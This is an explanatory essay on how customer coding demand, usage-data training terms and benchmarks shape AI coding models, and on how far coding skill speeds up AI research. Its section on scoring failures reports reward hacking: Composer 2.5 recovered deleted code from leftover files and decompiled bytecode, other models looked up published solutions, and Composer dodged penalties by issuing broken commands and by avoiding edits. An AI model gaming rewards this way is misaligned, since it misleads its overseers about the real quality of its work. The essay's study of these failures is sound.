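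Only a company with heavy traffic can train this way, because each update to the model requires users' responses to its current version, and responses to earlier versions can't be reused. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release a new version and gather the next batch of responses. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per cycle.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its agent model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and checks it on benchmarks before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that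 stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, users' dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may accumulate many of them.

Product use also shapes the practice tasks. Cursor chose Composer 2's training tasks to match what its customers do most often. It also built a benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions with coding agents, because public benchmarks looked so different from that work. The median CursorBench task has a 390-character description and requires changing 181 lines of code. Tasks in public bug-fixing benchmarks have descriptions of more than 1,000 characters and require changing about 7 to 10 lines.

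Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so its scores give a rough measure of what Cursor's training added:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |

The gain was largest on the test that most resembles the work Cursor's users do, possibly in part because Kimi had more room to improve there. All the scores in the table come from Cursor's own scaffold. Moonshot published a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, and measured against that score, the gain on that test would be less than one point. Composer 2 is still the clearest published case of customers' needs shaping a model's training. Cursor could focus on coding easily because it sold only coding tools. A lab that also serves lawyers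 and students would have to give up some ability in other areas to do the same.

A lab of that broader kind has since trained on Cursor's data. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, shortly before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, and its training included trillions of tokens recorded from Cursor's users and their agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceX was pitching the model more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot. Despite that focus and the large supply of coding data, Cursor says it deliberately kept the training broader than Composer 2.5's, adding science problems, research papers and office work.

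### Whose code may train a model

In August 2025, Anthropic switched from training on users' data only if they opted in to training on it unless they opt out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents the change as a new choice for users. The default matters because many people never change it. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to choose. If they allow training, Anthropic can keep their new and resumed sessions for five years, and otherwise for 30 days.

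GitHub made a similar change for Copilot on 24 April 2026, a month after announcing it in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). GitHub may now collect the suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around their cursor, their file names and their ratings. It can use private code that Copilot reads while someone is working on it, but it does not take code from private repositories that are just stored on its servers. It may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside companies that supply models.

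| | Anthropic | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| May train on, unless the user opts out | Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code | Free, Pro and Pro+ plans |
| Excluded | Business, government and education plans, and access through the API | Business and Enterprise plans |

Both companies exclude the sessions of their highest-paying customers from training. In the first half of 2026, subscriptions of every kind brought in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so the people whose sessions it may use under these terms probably account for no more than that. A bank that spends millions on Claude Code affects the next model only through its money and its complaints, while a student on a $20 plan also supplies training examples. If companies' code differs much from what individuals write at home, models will see the fewest real examples of the work that brings in the most revenue. Labs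 can fill the gap with purchased tasks, which is another reason for those tasks to imitate corporate software.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms of service have also barred customers from using a model's answers to develop competing models. A company that sells a code editor can therefore resell Claude's answers to programmers but may not train a rival to Claude on them. The rule is awkward to apply to usage data, because a record of a programmer accepting a suggestion contains both the programmer's judgment and the model's code. Cursor hasn't said which models the agents were running in the sessions it used to train Grok 4.5.

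### Where the scoring fails

A model trained on tests is rewarded for any method that passes them. While rebuilding deleted features, Composer 2.5 once found a leftover file in which a Python tool had stored information about the original program. It worked out the file's format and recovered the description of a missing function. In another case it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a finished program, to reconstruct code it was supposed to write. Both workarounds took skill, but Cursor wanted to teach the model to write the code itself. Other models have searched for published solutions or looked up later versions of the repository that the builder forgot to remove.

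Training compares each attempt's score with its group's average, so it reinforces such tricks most strongly on hard tasks, where honest success is rarest. If only one attempt in eight passes, and it passes by a trick, its advantage is +0.875. On an easy task that six of eight attempts solve honestly, each success gets only +0.25. This matters more now that labs are paying for ever harder tasks. Cursor uses other agents to look for such tricks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in an imitation of a user's computer, which is one reason to make the imitation close.

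A model can write poor code even when it doesn't cheat on the tests. Many different repairs will pass the same tests, and some will be hard for the next programmer to understand or change. Cursor adds rewards for style and penalties for bad habits, but a model can game these too. For example, it can lower a measure of complexity by splitting its code into needlessly small functions.

A different kind of error occurs when benchmark answers leak into the training data. Public benchmarks use old bugs from open-source projects, and labs train on copies of the same projects. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. Cursor designed CursorBench partly to avoid this problem, drawing on its own private code. A few months later, it found that an old copy of that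 code had accidentally been included in Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left CursorBench out of the results it published for the model.

User approval avoids some of these problems, since a programmer who needs a working payment system won't be satisfied by a trick. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. But Cursor's reward for its model Composer didn't always capture that. Cursor at first threw out sessions in which the model had issued a broken command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

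A harder problem is that users can approve of code that is wrong. In March 2026, Composer usually received its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit contains a fault that charges guests twice only when the clocks change, the programmer may accept it and keep it for months, and the training procedure will count it as a success. Hidden tests can catch such a fault if somebody wrote one for it, which is a good reason to use both tests and user feedback. GitHub reports "meaningful improvements" from training on data from Microsoft employees, but the only example it gives is that programmers accepted more suggestions in several languages.

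## How far software skill carries over to AI research

Researchers at AI labs write a lot of software, so a model that programs well should help them. But they also choose what to study and decide which results to believe, and some of their software is unlike anything a shop or a bank would order.

### The parts of AI research

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is the most detailed public list of what AI researchers do. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks, though too broadly to track how much of AI research can be automated. Epoch AI lists more than 60 tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits these ratings are quite subjective.

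The next table compares the main parts of AI research with the most similar work that ordinary customers pay for. The last column is a rough judgement about the skills involved.

| Part of the research | Example | Nearest commercial work | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Whether to spend a month on better data or a new training method | Deciding which features a product needs | Small |
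| Designing experiments | What to compare, and on how large a model | Comparing two versions of a web page | Some |
| Writing and debugging training code | Why a run crashes after an upgrade | Why a payment server crashes after an upgrade | Large |
| Making it run fast on many chips | Cutting the time that chips wait for each other | Speeding up a database | Some |
| Watching runs | Noticing that a model has stopped improving | Watching servers for faults | Large |
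| Reading results | Whether a small gain is real or luck | Analysing sales figures | Some |

Even where the overlap is large, training code can be wrong without failing, a difficulty that most commercial code lacks. A bug on a web page usually shows up as a button that doesn't work. A training program that accidentally skips a tenth of its data may run for weeks and produce a model only slightly worse than it should be. No test fails, so someone has to suspect the mistake before anyone can find it, and confirming it may take another expensive run.

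Speed is also worth much more to a lab than to most customers. Suppose 10,000 chips calculate for one second, then spend half a second exchanging results before continuing. The chips spend a third of their time waiting, which wastes as much computing capacity as leaving 3,333 of them switched off. Halving the wait would make the whole run 20% faster. Few buyers of coding assistants have 10,000 chips working on one problem, so few ask for help reducing this kind of delay.

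OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows which parts of their work researchers hand to agents. OpenAI sorted the tokens from its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's six groups. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens. Token counts understate the importance of planning, because a decision about what to study can fit into one sentence, while the code to test it may take thousands of lines.

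### What customers ask for

The best public evidence on what kind of code people want is an April 2025 study from Anthropic's Economic Index, which examined 500,000 coding conversations in Claude's chat product and Claude Code. JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of interactive websites, accounted for 31% of them. HTML and CSS, which set out a page's content and appearance, accounted for 28%. Python made up 14%, and many Python users are not doing AI research. Building parts of user interfaces was one of the most common tasks, at 12%, and developing web and mobile apps made up another 8%.

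The study dates from two months after Claude Code's preview, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs. Still, a model's knowledge of how to centre a picture on a page is little help to a researcher trying to keep 10,000 chips busy. Working methods carry over better than this kind of knowledge. Someone who finds a fault in a website by reading the logs, guessing the cause and testing the guess can find a fault in a training program the same way.

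Labs also need plenty of ordinary software. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The copies of its code base outgrew the disks and memory they ran on, and the usual way of queuing changes stopped being practical. Claude helped build a replacement, called Scion, while a team of seven people made the design decisions and reviewed every change. A large bank could need such a system too, so this is a case of general software skill speeding up an AI lab without anyone using it on a model.

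Researchers differ most from customers in how much they use coding agents. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. Over 20 working days, that is $48,000, or 32 times the $1,500 a month that the heaviest users of Claude Code on Anthropic's Enterprise plan spend. However, OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own agents. Emberson estimates how fast this internal use has been growing in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

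### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
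| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If agents completed 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from a tenth to nearly two-thirds would lift the overall rate from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A change that large seems unlikely among tasks of similar length, and researchers could equally have begun to delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. The agents probably did get better, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

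From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. If agents' ability to help with research came mainly from programming skill, we might expect the reverse, since monitoring involves less programming.

In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presents the 25% as a weakness in "core software engineering". That description is too broad, because serving code is a speciality. It has to give correct answers, waste as little chip time as possible and fit into a large system that other teams keep changing. Very few commercial customers write such code, so a model would get little practice at it from imitating their work. Alternatively, the serving tasks may simply have been longer or harder than the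 monitoring tasks, in which case the gap is weaker evidence of how skills carry over.

According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Agents were especially good at sorting out problems with internal research systems, which is close to the work commercial customers buy. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

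OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much work. That would be a large gain for a tool, but the question was hypothetical.

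### Carrying out experiments

*When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting them. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still far behind them at choosing goals in both kinds of work.

The strongest evidence for the first half of that statement is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make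 it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold figure as the speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. The comparison between models and people is still fair, since they all had the same task. The result also complicates the idea that models are bad at making code faster because customers seldom ask for it. The small program has a fixed goal and an automatic score, while OpenAI's serving code has to work inside a changing production system. Models seem to do well at research engineering when someone has turned it into a problem suited to reinforcement learning, even if customers don't have that problem.

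Anthropic has also tried giving Claude a more open question, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Performance had a floor, what the weak supervisor could do alone, and a ceiling, what the strong model could do if it trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured the fraction of the gap that each team recovered:

$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

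Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores in roughly a week, and a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed and designed all the experiments. They spent 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and quickly learn which ones worked, which researchers often can't do. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

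### Research benchmarks

Several groups built tests of research skill while agents were still poor at research. In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a training script faster. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours.

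OpenAI published MLE-bench in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science contest website. The best agent earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. In PaperBench, from April 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the best agent scored 21%. On a few of the papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41% after 48 hours.

Those scores came from models much weaker than today's. In CORE-Bench, a test similar to PaperBench but easier, the model gets a published paper's code and data and has to confirm the results. Anthropic reports that models scored about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench. The best public models had time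 horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These tests leave out much of a researcher's job, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do all of it. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which a benchmark can easily score, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code without a clear standard of success.

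### Whether better coders are better researchers

Models that do well on commercial coding tests generally do well on research tests too, but this is weak evidence that one skill carries over to the other, because newer models are better at almost everything. Scores on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark, rose from low single digits to saturation within two years, and scores on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark, rose in much the same way. Larger models with more pretraining could improve on both even if training on commercial code did not improve their research skills.

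The way to check is to compare models of equal general ability. Let *r*<sub>CR</sub> be the correlation between coding and research scores, and let *r*<sub>CG</sub> and *r*<sub>RG</sub> be the correlations of each with general ability. The correlation that remains once we hold general ability fixed is

$$r_{CR \cdot G} = \frac{r_{CR} - r_{CG}\, r_{RG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{CG}^2)(1 - r_{RG}^2)}}$$

Suppose models' coding and research scores have a high correlation of 0.90. If each also has a correlation of 0.95 with general ability, the correlation between them after controlling for general ability is about −0.03, so knowing that a model is unusually good at code for its general level wouldn't help us predict its research skill. If the correlations with general ability were only 0.80, the remaining correlation would be 0.72, and a specific link between the two skills would be much more likely.

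A 2025 Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for patterns in models' scores across many benchmarks. A single general factor explained much of the variation between models. The next factor distinguished models that were strong at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude. So a lab can apparently build models that are better at agentic work than their general ability would predict. This doesn't settle whether skill at commercial coding in particular helps with research, since both can involve agentic work.

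An experiment would be better evidence than any correlation. A lab could train one copy of a pretrained model on customers' software and another on something else with checkable answers, such as mathematics, then compare them on research tasks. Cursor's Composer 2 is about the closest published example. Training it for customers' work raised its score much more on the test closest to that work than on two other software tests. If gains shrink this much between kinds of software, they may shrink further in research, though the tests also differed in how much room they left for improvement.

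### The objection from judgement

Sceptics can accept the evidence about execution and still argue that research depends on choosing the right problem. After models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that they fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reported. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgement. When OpenAI examined a sample of the ideas behind its model GPT-6 Astra, the people it interviewed said the ideas came from humans.

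Anthropic has tried to measure Claude's judgement using its own researchers' work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher using Claude had taken a detour that wasted time. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview was judged better 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

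These were moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. We can combine the two results to estimate when a lab would do better to follow the model. If a fraction *p* of a researcher's decisions are detours, Mythos Preview would win about

$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p)$$

of all decisions, which exceeds one half only if more than 68% of the decisions are detours. A researcher that unreliable probably wouldn't last long at Anthropic. The model would be more useful as a second opinion, if people could tell when to take its advice.

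Anthropic answers sceptics that AI seldom advances through sudden insight. Ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never developed good judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. This is a good argument that AI could speed up research with people in charge, but a weaker one that it could do research on its own, because every round still involves deciding what to enlarge.

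Coding assistants may be starting to contribute research ideas as well as carry them out. The OpenAI interviewees who credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra said that Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

### More ideas, and the chips to test them

Faster programming can make up for mediocre judgement by letting researchers test more ideas. Zinner quotes interview notes from METR's study of Anthropic, in which one researcher described experiments that nobody used to attempt because each took a day or two to program. With Mythos Preview, programming them took almost no time. Another researcher said colleagues had found promising new directions because they could "spam 10 ideas" at a system of agents and see which worked.

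A simple example shows how far this can go. A researcher has 20 working days a month, one idea in ten works, and each idea takes half a day of thought:

| | Programming per idea | Ideas tested | Ideas that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 days | 8 | 0.8 |
| With agents | 0.1 days | 33 | 3.3 |
| With agents, but chips for only 15 tests | 0.1 days | 15 | 1.5 |

Agents quadruple the researcher's discoveries even though they contribute no good ideas of their own. A shortage of chips then removes more than half of that benefit, and the researcher must again choose which ideas to test, which is where judgement matters most. The extra ideas may also be worse than the first eight, since people tend to try their most promising ideas first.

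Figures for code output can exaggerate the gain. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the increase in productivity. One reason appears in a discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa of METR. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time programming, and each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If programming became free, they could at most double their other work, so they would need at most twice as much code. They could use 8 times as much only if they had previously spent at least seven-eighths of their time programming. Otherwise, some of the code must be less valuable, or code must be replacing other kinds of work.

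Economists often use a less rigid model, in which research output depends on labour *L* and computing for experiments *K*:

$$R = L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

Here α measures how much labour matters. If AI makes labour *u* times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, research speeds up by *u*<sup>α</sup>:

| Labour becomes | Research speeds up if α = 0.5 | If α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
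| 2 times as productive | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

Nobody knows α precisely, and it may change as agents improve. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of chips had also grown significantly, so the increase wasn't all due to agents.

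### Whether models are improving faster

If judgement and chips strictly limited progress, better coding agents would barely change its overall pace. METR tested this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its team spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR combined many benchmark results into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

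The index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

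METR was much surer that the pace had increased than it was about the cause. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the increase, and one employee thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, but it doesn't mention that METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, which reinforcement learning improves most easily. Some of the acceleration could come from more training on such tasks, with less improvement in work that is harder to score.

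Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how productive researchers would have to be if the pace really had doubled. Capabilities grow partly because labs use more computing for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing accounted for a fraction *s* of the old growth and hasn't sped up, better methods must now arrive faster by a factor of

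$$\frac{2 - s}{1 - s}$$

This is 2.5 if *s* is a third and 3 if it is a half, close to Cotra's own range. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3. With α at 0.5, labour would have to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Because the easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra settles on about 10 times, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra notes fits well. That agreement is less impressive given a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, in which the median answer was 4 times. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than that. In May, METR concluded that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk, citing its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of estimating such gains. If α were 0.25, even a gain of 12 times would speed up the search for methods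 by only 1.9 times.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed an index of how much AI research and development AI performs. The index depends less on people's impressions of their own output. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must complete most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, which is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Anthropic weights tasks by the time they take people so that quick tasks don't dominate the index, but Claude supplies some of the ratings.

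Google DeepMind had similar tools but found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If agents need that much attention, a lab can have AI write most of its code and still save its researchers little time.

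By late November the company's account had changed. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and Google had a commercial interest in promoting the series of models it had recently released. But the October finding described past progress, and agents could have begun to help improve the newest models before the effect appeared in a long-run trend.

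## Whether coding skill would have led without the market

AI labs would have had reasons to train their models on code even without paying customers. Software can check much of the code that models write, programmers have published huge amounts of code, the engineers who build models write software themselves, and labs want to automate their own research. If these reasons would have been enough on their own, customers have sped up AI research mainly by paying for chips.

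### Work that a program can check

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. The ideal task has five properties:

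- People agree on what a good solution is.
- A checker needs only seconds to judge one.
- It can judge many at the same time.
- Its verdicts closely match the real quality of the solutions.
- It can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

Coding has most of these properties, though tests often miss faults. A model can attempt a task with these properties many times and learn from each batch of attempts. Wei therefore expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five.

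Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have since solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmark record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so we can't use it to measure how much ease of checking matters.

A comparison between kinds of software task is more useful. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates time horizons in early 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These horizons were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the essay's author had expected them to be only about 4 times as long. The estimate is partly a personal judgement, based on trials that included two projects that would each have taken people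 3 to 30 years. Agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was poor. Customers pay for both hard-to-check and easy-to-check software, so the market probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

Much of coding's advantage seems to arise while the agent is working rather than during training. An agent that can write its own tests can keep correcting its mistakes until the program passes. Redwood Research believes that being able to check its own work helps an agent more than having trained on work that others could check. Coding would then lead even if labs trained equally hard on everything, so the lead alone doesn't show that labs favoured it.

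Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar case to Wei's in a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). He argued that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each one. By the following spring, he was giving the market a role too. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) attributes models' uneven skills to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He says labs build more training environments for skills that are worth more money, such as coding. Many other tasks would be just as easy to check, he says, but labs probably left them out because they were less useful economically.

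Money can also make a task easier to check. Code is tedious to check by reading, but quick to check once somebody has written good tests, and a lab that expects coding revenue can pay people to write them. Karpathy thinks labs could make almost any work checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge a piece of writing. How easily a task can be checked also depends on how good models already are. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over three years, on one research-reproduction task. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. Some of coding's apparent natural advantage may therefore result from earlier spending on code.

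### Public code and engineers' own needs

Extra data can improve a model at a skill that has little market, as it did with chess. Karpathy says GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because a large amount of chess data had gone into its pretraining. Hardly anyone was paying for a language model that played chess, but somebody at OpenAI had decided to add the data. Labs don't have to decide to add code for a model to start learning it, because programmers have published so much that any large collection of internet text will include some.

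Robotics has the opposite problem, with a potentially enormous market but little data. OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020, and Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, later cited the limited supply of robot data as a reason (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The company focused instead on training language models on human writing.

OpenAI started a new robotics team in 2024 and disbanded it in 2026, moving the researchers to other teams. By then, researchers had connected GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, directly to robots and found that it could do some of the work surprisingly well. If a model can gain some skill with robots from training on other things, models might also have gained a good part of today's coding skill without coding customers.

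Public code explains AI models' early start in coding better than their recent progress. Labs already had most of the world's public code in 2022, but that year's coding tools could do little more than finish a line or a short function.

According to the argument from engineers' own needs, coding would have an advantage even at a lab with no customers, because engineers get faster and clearer feedback on tools they use themselves. Someone who builds a coding agent and uses it all day notices a fault within minutes and knows what a good repair would look like, while a team that builds a tool for accountants has to wait for accountants to complain and may not understand the complaint.

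Epoch AI studied 41 of the main contributors to OpenAI's public repository for Codex, a coding agent that they can use while they help build it. The study used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The estimates are only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

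Engineers now have a strong interest in better coding models, but they had less when labs made their early choices, because models then wrote very little of the engineers' code. Codex is also a commercial product, so engineers who improve it for themselves improve it for customers too.

### Research automation as the aim

Another explanation is that labs always meant to automate AI research and started with code because it was the first part a model could do. The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, to outpace every rival. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises what follows as a rapid rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

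The group's forecasting milestones also measure AI's value to the lab itself rather than to customers. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading lab would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached when a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

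Under this explanation, labs have a reason to accept years of losses, because being first to automate research could be worth more than any year's coding sales if it put a lab far ahead of its rivals. The explanation also fits what Anthropic told investors about closing the loop.

However, a lab that cared only about research would want more than skill at ordinary software. Redwood Research points out that most current AI research is not easy to check, because it needs expensive experiments or good judgement about ideas and results. Practice at repairing websites helps little with either. Labs may still train on ordinary software because that is the training they know how to do, so the mismatch weakens the research explanation but doesn't rule it out.

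### Where market size and checkability disagree

Software has a large market and is often easy to check, so its progress fits nearly every explanation. Other kinds of work are more informative because they have only some of software's advantages. In this table, the middle three columns are rough judgements:

| Work | Market | Cheap to check | Public examples | How models have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
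| Software | Large | Often | Many | Long time horizons, rising fast |
| Mathematics | Small | Often | Many | Proved major open results in 2026 |
| Office tasks done by clicking on a screen | Large | On benchmarks | Few | Much shorter horizons than software in 2025 |
| Freelance projects | Large | Seldom | Some | Best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year |

Mathematics is the clearest evidence that labs can develop a skill in AI models without much of a market for it. Few customers pay for proofs, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Labs may have had other reasons to train for mathematics, such as publicity, and practice at coding may have improved the models' mathematics. Still, this progress suggests that labs could also have brought coding to a very high level without customers.

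METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares progress in several fields using nine existing benchmarks. It uses a curve similar to the one behind METR's other time horizons:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2 (h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it set β at 0.6, the average for its own tasks.

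In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons doubled about every 3 months on one set of mock contest problems, compared with roughly every 4 months on METR's software and research tasks. Coding was therefore one of several fields in which models were strong, and the others had much smaller markets.

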